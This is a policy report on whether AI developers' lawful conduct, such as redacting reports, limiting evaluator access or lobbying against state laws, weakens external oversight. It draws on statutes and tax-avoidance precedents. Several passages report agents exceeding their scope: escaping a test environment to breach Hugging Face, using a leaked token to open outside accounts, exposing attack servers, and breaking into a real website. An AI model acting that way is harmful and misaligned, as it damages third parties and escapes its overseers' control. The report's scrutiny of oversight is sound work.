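# Whether lawful conduct by AI developers can undermine external safety oversight

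## What external oversight of AI developers consists of and what the law requires

External oversight of an AI developer is scrutiny of its safety by people it does not control, such as regulators, outside evaluators, independent researchers and the public. This report concerns the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These companies test their own models and employ safety staff. Outsiders want to check that work because a company has commercial reasons to judge itself leniently, and because many of the people a serious failure would hurt have no say in how the company runs.

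A developer can limit what outsiders learn while staying formally lawful, which means breaking no legal rule in force where and when it acts. For instance, it can redact a report or restrict a powerful model to its own staff. Some critics think such conduct keeps up the appearance of scrutiny without the substance, while some defenders see it as the ordinary use of rights that every company has. To judge between them, one has to know what outsiders need from a developer and how much of it the law requires the developer to provide.

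### The information gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outsiders mostly do not, because developers leave much of this undisclosed and treat some of it as proprietary. The report accepts that developers can have good reasons for withholding details of training data, such as protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive edge or making a model more secure. Nondisclosure can also hide bad practice, according to the report, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material, and the two look the same from outside.

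Most outsiders also cannot get around the gap by building and studying a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so a researcher with a paid account may be studying a weaker model.

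Outsiders can learn about a frontier model in two ways: disclosure, where the developer gives them a document it has written, and access, where they examine the model, internal records or staff directly. Disclosure is limited by the developer's candour and the quality of its own tests, whereas access lets outsiders choose the questions.

### Five channels, and who can close them

Regulators need documents, prompt reports of accidents and, in hard cases, the model itself. They are the only outsiders who can compel a developer to provide these, and only as far as a statute allows.

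Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that a developer allows to test its models or review its safety work. They need access to an unreleased model, enough time with it and the records of internal tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that auditors "need access to people, primarily" and that a million documents help them no more than none.

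Developers can generally refuse all of this oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations and stand to gain from more auditing, but their account fits what others told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said there that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Anthropic has since announced embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with employee-like access. It did this through an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm, and had no legal duty to do so.

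Independent researchers ask for much less, just an account on a public product and the freedom to probe it. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessment relies on public products and public information. The developer can still close the account, and it alone decides which models to sell.

Employees are the exception because they already have the information, but they need the developer not to punish them for passing it on. A confidentiality agreement or the prospect of dismissal can keep them quiet unless the law protects them.

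Published safety documents reach the most people. They include system cards, which are reports that accompany a new model, and safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will manage severe risks. The developer writes these documents, so it controls them almost completely. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the company got its test results.

### The law in December 2026

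Four statutes bear directly on these channels. They put far more weight on disclosure than on access.

| Law | Start date | Whom it covers | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Companies that place such models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Disclosure, plus access for the Commission and experts it appoints |
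| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same computing and revenue thresholds as California | Disclosure, plus access for an auditor whom the developer hires |

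The European Union has the most extensive rules. Under its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the necessary technical access, including access to source code.

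This access is substantial, but only the Commission and the people it picks have it. Academics and nonprofit evaluators gain no general right of access. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it.

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead lists things that developers must write and publish. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks that framework. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send that office periodic summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and these summaries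 are exempt from the state's public-records law.

None of these requirements gives outsiders access to the developer. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risk, and the report on each model must state the extent of their involvement. On a plain reading, a developer that used no third parties could meet both duties by stating that it used none.

SB 53 gives employees more protection. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop staff who work on the risk of critical incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. This covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that those employees can also sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties.

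New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and incident reports, with 72 hours to report an incident. Another firm's comparison, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that the New York Act requires no independent audit and has no whistleblower provisions. It also says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff, with monthly updates. That appears to be a mistake, because California's SB 53 already requires such a channel on much the same terms.

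In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to legislate, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says its law is the only one of the three that requires an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

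The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute's duties on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. This does not establish whether the model is safe, since a developer with an unambitious framework could follow it faithfully and earn a clean report. NPR could write, months after Illinois had acted, that no law mandates third-party evaluation, partly because the audits had not begun and partly because they will examine compliance rather than test models.

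The state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The drafters evidently foresaw that officials might obtain one, since they exempted unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests.

Two California bills addressed who may audit AI, but neither would have forced a developer to admit an auditor. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. California still required no independent audit when Davis Wright Tremaine compared the states in July 2026, but the legislative session had not ended, so the comparison does not settle what became of either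 bill.

Some people think this kind of regime is about right for now. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

Congress has passed no comparable law, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in autumn 2026 is voluntary. The Trump administration has instead tried to overturn state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat some of them as preempted (overridden by federal law). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November that none of these steps is a statute.

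State AI laws remain in force for now, but Congress could displace some of them by statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full revised text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what the party will do about AI and expect that states may move faster. At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator, an industry representative and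 a privacy advocate still disagreed about how far a national law should displace state laws, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

### Four meanings of "legal"

People who call a developer's conduct legal may mean any of four things, and arguments about oversight often slide from one to another.

Conduct may be lawful because a rule permits it. For example, SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety documents when necessary to protect trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

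Conduct may be lawful because no rule covers it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. None of the three American statutes sets a minimum, so a developer can offer four days or no time at all.

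"Legal" sometimes covers conduct whose lawfulness is disputed or untested. For example, a developer might stop sending reports to a state because it believes that federal law has preempted the state's statute. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal would give that belief some support. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November 2026.

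People sometimes call conduct "lawful" when they mean only that nobody was penalized for it. A developer that reported a critical incident to California after six weeks would have broken the 15-day rule, and so acted unlawfully, even if the Attorney General chose not to sue and it paid no penalty.

Only conduct that a rule permits, or that no rule covers, can show whether *lawful* conduct undermines oversight. The late report is evidence of weak enforcement, a separate problem with a different remedy. The preemption case can't be counted either way because the courts have not settled the question. Whether conduct is lawful also depends on place and date. A large developer that commissions no outside audit breaks no rule in Illinois in December 2026 but will be in breach there in 2028. In California, it will not be in breach in 2028 unless the law changes.

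## The case that lawful conduct can defeat oversight

Critics who take this view can accept that a developer breaks no rule when it turns away an evaluator or redacts a report. They worry about the combined effect of many such decisions. Outsiders can correct a problem only if someone gains access to the model or the records, detects the problem, reports it to people with some power over the developer, and gets one of them to act. A developer can lawfully weaken every step. It can keep a model beyond the reach of EU rules, limit the time and scope of a test, redact the findings, and lobby against the powers of the officials who would read them.

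One case from 2026 comes close to an example of lawful conduct defeating oversight. In July, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Their scope was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. No American statute required OpenAI to admit them. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach either, because the statute defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside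 an evaluation.

In Europe, however, the scope of the reporting duty is legally uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report another incident, involving the software repository RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach in Australia. It is therefore too early to call OpenAI's conduct lawful in either case.

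Once auditors have written a critical report, a developer may not need to obstruct anyone, because it can carry on as before if nobody can make it respond. *AI auditing* (2024) found that audits of AI systems, unlike those in more mature audit industries, do not consistently lead to recalls, redesigns or new regulation.

### A worked illustration

Suppose that outsiders have a 0.8 chance of gaining access, a 0.7 chance of detecting a given problem, a 0.9 chance of reporting it and a 0.6 chance of getting someone to act. These numbers are invented. Multiplied together they give the chance that the problem is corrected:

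0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30

Now suppose that the developer lawfully lowers each chance by a fifth:

0.64 × 0.56 × 0.72 × 0.48 ≈ 0.12

Outsiders used to correct about 30 per cent of such problems and now correct about 12 per cent. Four cuts of a fifth leave 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of any starting figure. Cutting one step alone would have lowered the rate only to 24 per cent. Someone who reviews the developer's decisions one at a time will see four modest restrictions, each perhaps with a decent reason such as protecting trade secrets, and may never notice that outsiders now correct fewer than half as many problems as before.

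The damage could be greater than the calculation suggests. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens on how scrutiny after the event also affects conduct beforehand, because people who expect a bad verdict change their policies to avoid it. A developer that expects outsiders to catch one problem in eight has less reason to be careful than one that expects them to catch one in three.

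A weak audit can also give false reassurance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, cites research on New York City's hiring-algorithm law, under which an audit may comply without fully assessing bias. According to the study, such audits can lend credibility to inadequate systems. If regulators scrutinize a system less because it has been audited, a restricted audit may leave the public worse off than no audit would.

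### What the sum assumes

The calculation treats the four steps as independent. Multiplying is still correct if each number is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. But changing one number while holding the others fixed can give the wrong result, because in practice access affects detection. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and challenged teams to find it. A team with the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model did not. A developer that grants only limited access may therefore leave the first number at 0.8 and halve the second.

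How much shallow access hinders an auditor depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. Seeing the internals was decisive when the auditor had to spot a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. An auditor can thus sometimes make up for poor access with other resources. The experiments used small classifiers and four openly available language models, so they show that this is possible but not how much more of those resources an auditor would need for a frontier model.

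The calculation also assumes that nobody else will catch what this channel misses. Suppose there is a second channel, such as an employee who might go to a regulator. If it works independently and has the same 30 per cent chance of success, the two together would correct about 51 per cent of problems. If the developer weakens only the first, the total falls to about 39 per cent, a much smaller loss than before. If it weakens both in the same way, the total falls to about 23 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest where one company can restrict evaluators, researchers and staff at once.

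Outsiders can also try again. Kun describes accountability as a similar chain of steps, in which a body that cannot reach a judgement may go back and ask for more information or reopen the discussion. If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of correcting a problem, three independent attempts would correct about a third of problems. But the same restriction may well defeat all three, and even a successful retry can come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about tobacco, where lawsuits eventually revealed what the cigarette companies knew, but only after devastating consequences for public health.

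### Four ways to manage what outsiders learn

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* gives the most developed account of how firms hide risks. It draws on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the practices that can hide AI risks into four kinds. Each kind has a historical precedent, but only the lawful precedents support the argument here, because nobody disputes that fraud can defeat oversight.

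**Information generation** means influencing what research is done and how. The American chemical industry shows how companies can do this lawfully by not running tests. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stay there without new safety tests unless the Environmental Protection Agency required them, which was a slow process. In 1998 the agency found no public data on basic toxicity for 43 per cent of the roughly 3,000 chemicals produced or imported in the largest volumes. Some manufacturers may have held unpublished results, but a company that had never tested its product generally broke no law and had no findings to report.

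**Information visibility** concerns who inside and outside the firm sees the results. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with their publication in medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective. The regulator therefore had data that doctors reading the journals did not. This too was generally lawful, since American law did not then require companies to publish their results. It was not always clear what was lawful, though. New York sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud in 2004 over unpublished trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children, and the company settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the question.

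AI companies are similarly free to withhold their findings. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies employ large teams of internal researchers and have no obligation to share what they find. SB 53's disclosure duties limit that freedom for large frontier developers but do not end it.

**Perceived credibility** is how far people trust the evidence they see. The standard precedent, often cited by critics of AI companies, is the tobacco industry's campaign of denial. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts, the companies learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer, then funded denial for decades. But in 2006 a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the major American cigarette makers had broken racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public about smoking. Because the campaign was fraudulent, it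 can't show what lawful conduct does.

A milder example from AI fits the argument better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an openly political article on which five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed industry affiliations, including senior roles at companies that AI regulation might affect. The paper criticizes this as falling short of ethical standards for research disclosure but does not allege that it broke a law.

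**Information acknowledgment** covers ways to avoid or limit recognition that a risk exists. Tobacco is again a precedent, but its legal status is mixed. *INDRA* (2026), which presents a search tool for industry archives, mentions witness coaching and "caution in writing" seminars that the industry's lawyers organised. Advising staff to write carefully is ordinarily lawful, as is preparing a witness who will tell the truth. However, the 2006 ruling found that lawyers had played a central part in the tobacco fraud, so the seminars should not be treated as innocent caution.

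That leaves chemicals and pharmaceuticals as the clear precedents. Congress later changed the law in both industries, requiring public reporting of results from many drug trials in 2007 and making it easier for the Environmental Protection Agency to order chemical tests in 2016. These reforms are decent evidence that lawful conduct had left outsiders without information they needed. They also show that such a gap can close once legislators know about it, although this took forty years for chemicals.

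Ezell and Bucknall propose seven categories of policy to counter these practices in AI: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity, risk assessment by outsiders, limits on confidentiality, protection for people who report risks, wider legal privileges and mandatory experiments. The privileges, which look odd on a list of transparency measures, are presumably meant to make firms more willing to study risks by preventing the resulting memos from being used against them in court.

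### How 43 challenges to AI systems fared

Precedents from other industries show that these practices are possible. To see whether organisations using AI behave similarly, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the organisations behind them. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier academic studies and the press, which left 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and general online discussion, and they stopped collecting when new cases no longer revealed anything new.

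The organisations tended to push back, and two of their tactics bear directly on oversight. One was to restrict who could challenge a system, when, or in which forum. Pi and colleagues code this in nine cases, and their text describes it in two more. For example, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government prevents the company from withdrawing its services, so employees who objected had little to gain by protesting. OpenAI uses its terms of service to try to confine certain disputes to individual arbitration. The other tactic was to argue that the law did not apply to them. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, argued unsuccessfully that an Illinois privacy statute did not apply to it because it was based in New York.

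The other tactic, deliberate opacity, appears in 16 cases, five of which also involved restrictions on who could bring a challenge. When disabled people in Idaho questioned cuts to their care budgets, the state claimed the formula behind the cuts was a trade secret. The claimants then argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the decision. This led to a 2017 settlement that required Idaho to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt over the delays, and the reform was still incomplete in 2026, fourteen years after the case began.

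These tactics often failed in the end. In five of the nine cases coded as restricting challenges, the organisation abandoned the system or a wider reform followed, at least in part. Courts rejected several of the legal arguments. The organisations more reliably gained time, and the delay hurt the challengers. The study probably understates how well secrecy works because it relied on public sources, so its 43 cases could not include a problem hidden so thoroughly that nobody complained.

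Most of the cases also concern public bodies and companies that use AI, rather than frontier developers. The two closest to frontier safety are the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems and a 2025 hunger strike aimed at Anthropic. Pi and colleagues code both as drawing only a symbolic response or none. No rule required the developers to answer, so they did not need to restrict anyone's rights or invoke a trade secret.

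Across the whole set, challenges did worse when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened an organisation's core interests. Most disputes about frontier risk meet both conditions. Pi and colleagues suggest that challengers in this position should first gather evidence and win procedural safeguards. That advice is hard to follow against a frontier developer, even at the first of the four steps, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

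## The case for treating lawful conduct as legitimate

Defenders of AI developers can agree that outsiders often learn too little and still deny that the companies have done anything wrong. In their view, legislatures should decide what companies owe the public and announce it in advance. A company that has met those duties may refuse to do more, and anyone who wants more should change the law. The most careful writing on this position concerns tax, where lawyers have long argued about conduct that follows the wording of a statute but defeats its purpose.

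### Fair notice

Both sides of the argument cite the case of Evelyn Gregory, who owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If her company had sold the shares and paid her the profit, it would have owed tax on the gain and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend. In September 1928 she instead set up a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it six days later so that the shares came to her. She sold them for $133,333.33 and paid a much smaller tax. The statute exempted gains distributed in a corporate "reorganization", and her transfer matched the statute's definition of that term.

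The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory because every step had really happened and her motive was irrelevant. On appeal, Hand (1934), in *Helvering v. Gregory*, agreed that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and added that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". But he ruled against her because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes", and Congress had meant the exemption for companies that reorganize for business reasons. Gregory's new company did no business. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). According to a summary by the law firm Freeman Law, *Gregory v. Helvering*, the court affirmed the right to avoid tax by lawful means but held that meeting the statute's technical terms was not enough.

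Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, went further in the taxpayer's favour in *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v Duke of Westminster* (1935). The Duke had signed deeds promising his staff weekly sums for up to seven years. The deed for his gardener, Frank Allman, promised 38 shillings a week in recognition of past service. Allman kept working and drew only enough in wages to bring his total up to his old pay. The Duke paid no more than before, but he could deduct the deed payments from his taxable income, unlike wages.

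The Duke won *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster*. In a passage that lawyers still quote, Lord Tomlin said that someone who succeeds in ordering his affairs to reduce his tax "cannot be compelled to pay an increased tax", however little the authorities appreciate his ingenuity. Even Lord Atkin, who dissented, accepted that rich and poor alike have a legal right to arrange their income to pay the least tax.

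Hand later turned the legal point into a moral one. Dissenting in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Newman* (1947), he wrote that taxes are enforced exactions rather than voluntary contributions, and that to demand more in the name of morals is "mere cant". The essay *Avoidance Evasion and Taxpayer Morality* (2014) warns governments against using morality as a stopgap by declining to draw a line between avoidance and evasion and then punishing companies whose conduct falls between the two.

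AI developers could make the same complaint. If legislators think SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model were too few, they can set a minimum by law. It would be unfair to fine OpenAI for failing to guess that minimum beforehand.

The argument from fair notice is convincing about fines. It is much less convincing about criticism, since fair notice doesn't entitle anyone to trust, and a reader may reasonably put little weight on a four-day test. It also doesn't prevent a legislature from setting a longer testing period for future models.

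The comparison with tax is also limited because the duty not to endanger other people, unlike the duty to pay tax, does not depend on a statute. Hand could say that morals add nothing to what people owe in tax because only a statute creates the debt. But a manufacturer that knows its product is dangerous and keeps quiet does wrong even if no regulator has asked. A developer that withholds evidence of a serious danger therefore needs a better defence than the Duke did.

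*Gregory* also undermines the idea that judging conduct by a law's purpose means applying an unwritten rule. Gregory lost under a written rule that the court read in light of its purpose, and she owed only the tax she had tried to avoid. The case may therefore help against a developer that claims a statutory exemption meant for others. It does not help where no rule covers the conduct, as with the length of SecureBio's test, because a court has no text to interpret. The law has since moved away from the *Duke of Westminster* principle, which Stevens (2013) calls "no longer sacrosanct", and several countries have adopted general anti-avoidance rules.

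### Katz's defence of avoision

Fair notice explains why a court may have to let someone use a loophole. The law professor Leo Katz goes further and argues that using one can be morally innocent. His book *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996) defends "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Painter (2024), in *Avoision*, instead applies the word to conduct that is very likely, though not certain, to be illegal. Katz's defence requires the person to have kept to the prescribed form, so it would not cover a developer that turned out to have broken the law.

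Alexander retells Katz's opening example in *Ill-Gotten Gains*, a review of Katz's book of the same title. Mildred knows that Abigail, a rival actress, has been unfaithful to her husband. Threatening to tell him unless Abigail skips an audition would be blackmail. Instead, Mildred posts the husband a letter about the affair, timed to arrive during the audition, and tells Abigail it is on its way. Abigail stays home to intercept it, and Mildred gets the part. Katz thinks Mildred has gained what a blackmailer would gain without committing blackmail, either legally or morally.

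Most people would say that Mildred has found a gap in the law but is still morally a blackmailer. On this view, loopholes exist because legislators have to write blunt rules, whereas morality has no drafting errors to exploit. Katz replies that people also look for loopholes in religious doctrines and in their own consciences, which no legislator drafted.

Katz's main argument is that any morality not based solely on consequences must take into account how a result comes about. Many people think it wrong to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, but permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the form of the act must matter. If form matters, Katz argues, someone who gets the forbidden result through a permitted form has done nothing wrong.

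A developer could use this reasoning. It may turn an evaluator away or admit one on narrow terms. If both are permissible, setting narrow terms does not become wrong because the developer hopes they will keep unfavorable findings out of the report.

Alexander thinks Katz is mistaken, though he says the book would be important if there were even a chance it was right. Another review, the Boston Fed's *The Good, the Bad, and the Legally Permissible* (1999), complains that Katz never states the principles that decide which forms count. That is a serious gap for anyone applying his theory to AI, where people still disagree about what a proper outside evaluation requires.

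Katz's view of fraud limits the defence further. According to the same review, he treats the right not to be defrauded as so basic that people cannot sign it away. A developer that deliberately passed off a narrow test as a thorough one would be deceiving people who rely on it, and could hardly use the form of the contract as a defence. The defence works best for a developer that restricts a test and openly says so.

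### Whether loopholes are worth closing

Katz later argued that loopholes are a by-product of weighing several considerations at once. Overcoming Bias' *More Random Hypocrisy* explains his comparison with elections in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lawmakers who weigh several aims can have similarly circular preferences, so the result depends on how a clever lawyer frames the choice. If he is right, better drafting will not remove every loophole.

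Trying to close tax loopholes can also lead to more avoidance. Elkins (2024) describes in *Embracing Tax Avoidance* how each crackdown starts another round, as planners find a way past the new restriction. The economist James Hines argues that a government that closes loopholes quickly makes it more valuable to be the first to find a new one. It may then draw more resources into avoidance than a government that reforms slowly.

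That is a good reason to reform tax law patiently. There is less room for delay in AI oversight, because a government can make up lost revenue through other taxes but cannot undo an accident by adopting a safety rule afterward.

Exploiting loopholes can also do some good. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) set out ways firms might get around the EU's AI Act. To count as avoision in their taxonomy, a practice must comply with the Act's letter, go against its intent and make economic sense for the firm. Yet they concede that loopholes may be inherent in written law, and that exploiting them sometimes produces "socially beneficial innovation".

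Working around a rule might lead to useful innovation. A developer that wants to stay below a computing threshold has a reason to build a model that achieves more with less computation, which could benefit everyone. But one historical example used to support this argument gives it less support. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to get similar crops that the rules did not cover. Breeders had used such methods for decades, so the loophole led producers to an old technique rather than a new one. The argument is weaker still for restrictions on information, since redacting an evaluator's report does not produce a better model.

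### Secrets, and tests that go wrong

Developers also give practical reasons for limiting access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a company may reasonably want to protect. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Details of its architecture, or internal design, would help competitors, and outsiders can sometimes infer them just from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them.

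Evaluators may need much of the same information. For example, they may want a version of a model without safeguards to find out the worst the model can do, but that is the version a developer has most reason to restrict access to.

Evaluators also need to keep some information private, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and the score will then mean little. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the evaluator and the model's owner each need information that the other wants to hide. An owner may not care about the test questions, but it may want to watch the evaluator work to check that nobody breaks the agreed limits, and it will then see the questions.

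Some developers also say that watching evaluators work improves the test. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer could provide most of that benefit by giving evaluators more access and information, which would reduce their independence less than watching them would.

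Testing can also do harm directly. OpenAI (2026) reported two incidents from outside cyber evaluations that summer. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these two, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

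The second incident did more damage. Irregular, a security firm, told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. One model broke into the site, then found and used credentials for operating it. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

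OpenAI says both failures came from how the evaluators had set up their tests, though it has an interest in who is blamed. It promised to review its approach to isolation and monitoring. The failures justify making both stricter when someone tests a model's hacking skills with the safeguards off, but they do not justify refusing an auditor who wants to read incident logs or interview staff. Keeping tests inside the company would not remove the danger, since the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own testing.

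The secrecy problem may have a technical solution. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets outsiders query a system without seeing the system itself. In a 2023 pilot, researchers wrote code using mock data from the video platform Dailymotion, and the company reviewed the code before running it on the real data. The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

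A later trial tested an Anthropic model on the UK institute's biology questions without showing Anthropic the questions or the institute the model's weights. The model and the questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that issued certificates proving it had run only code both parties had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

However, the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions were public too, so neither party had a real secret to protect. Beers and Toner say the largest models would still require significant engineering work. Bucknall and colleagues add that the trial covered only benchmarking, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and that the institute had to know the model's architecture. Such an enclave also cannot replace an interview with an engineer.

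Beers and Toner nevertheless conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. The GPT-2 trial is too modest to support that conclusion for a frontier model, but it does make a blanket refusal harder to defend, because a developer should now have to explain why such a method would not work for the particular test. The developer could still refuse, since the owner in both trials could veto any question. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation to require cooperation with important research. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed duty could seriously compromise a model's security, so such legislation would need careful drafting.

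### Cooperation without a duty

Because outside evaluations are mostly voluntary, defenders can also appeal to fairness. Suppose one company gives evaluators four days and publishes their findings, while another gives them no access. Critics may well focus on the first company's deadlines and redactions, because its evaluation gave them something to complain about. If the second company escapes attention, other developers will conclude that keeping evaluators out is safest.

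Critics who fault a company for giving evaluators limited access might discourage the cooperation they need, so they should judge a company that admits no evaluators at least as harshly. How much credit the first company deserves depends on what it tells the public. If it reports that evaluators had four days and lists what they could not examine, readers know more than they would have without the test. If it says only that independent experts tested the model, a weak audit may falsely reassure readers.

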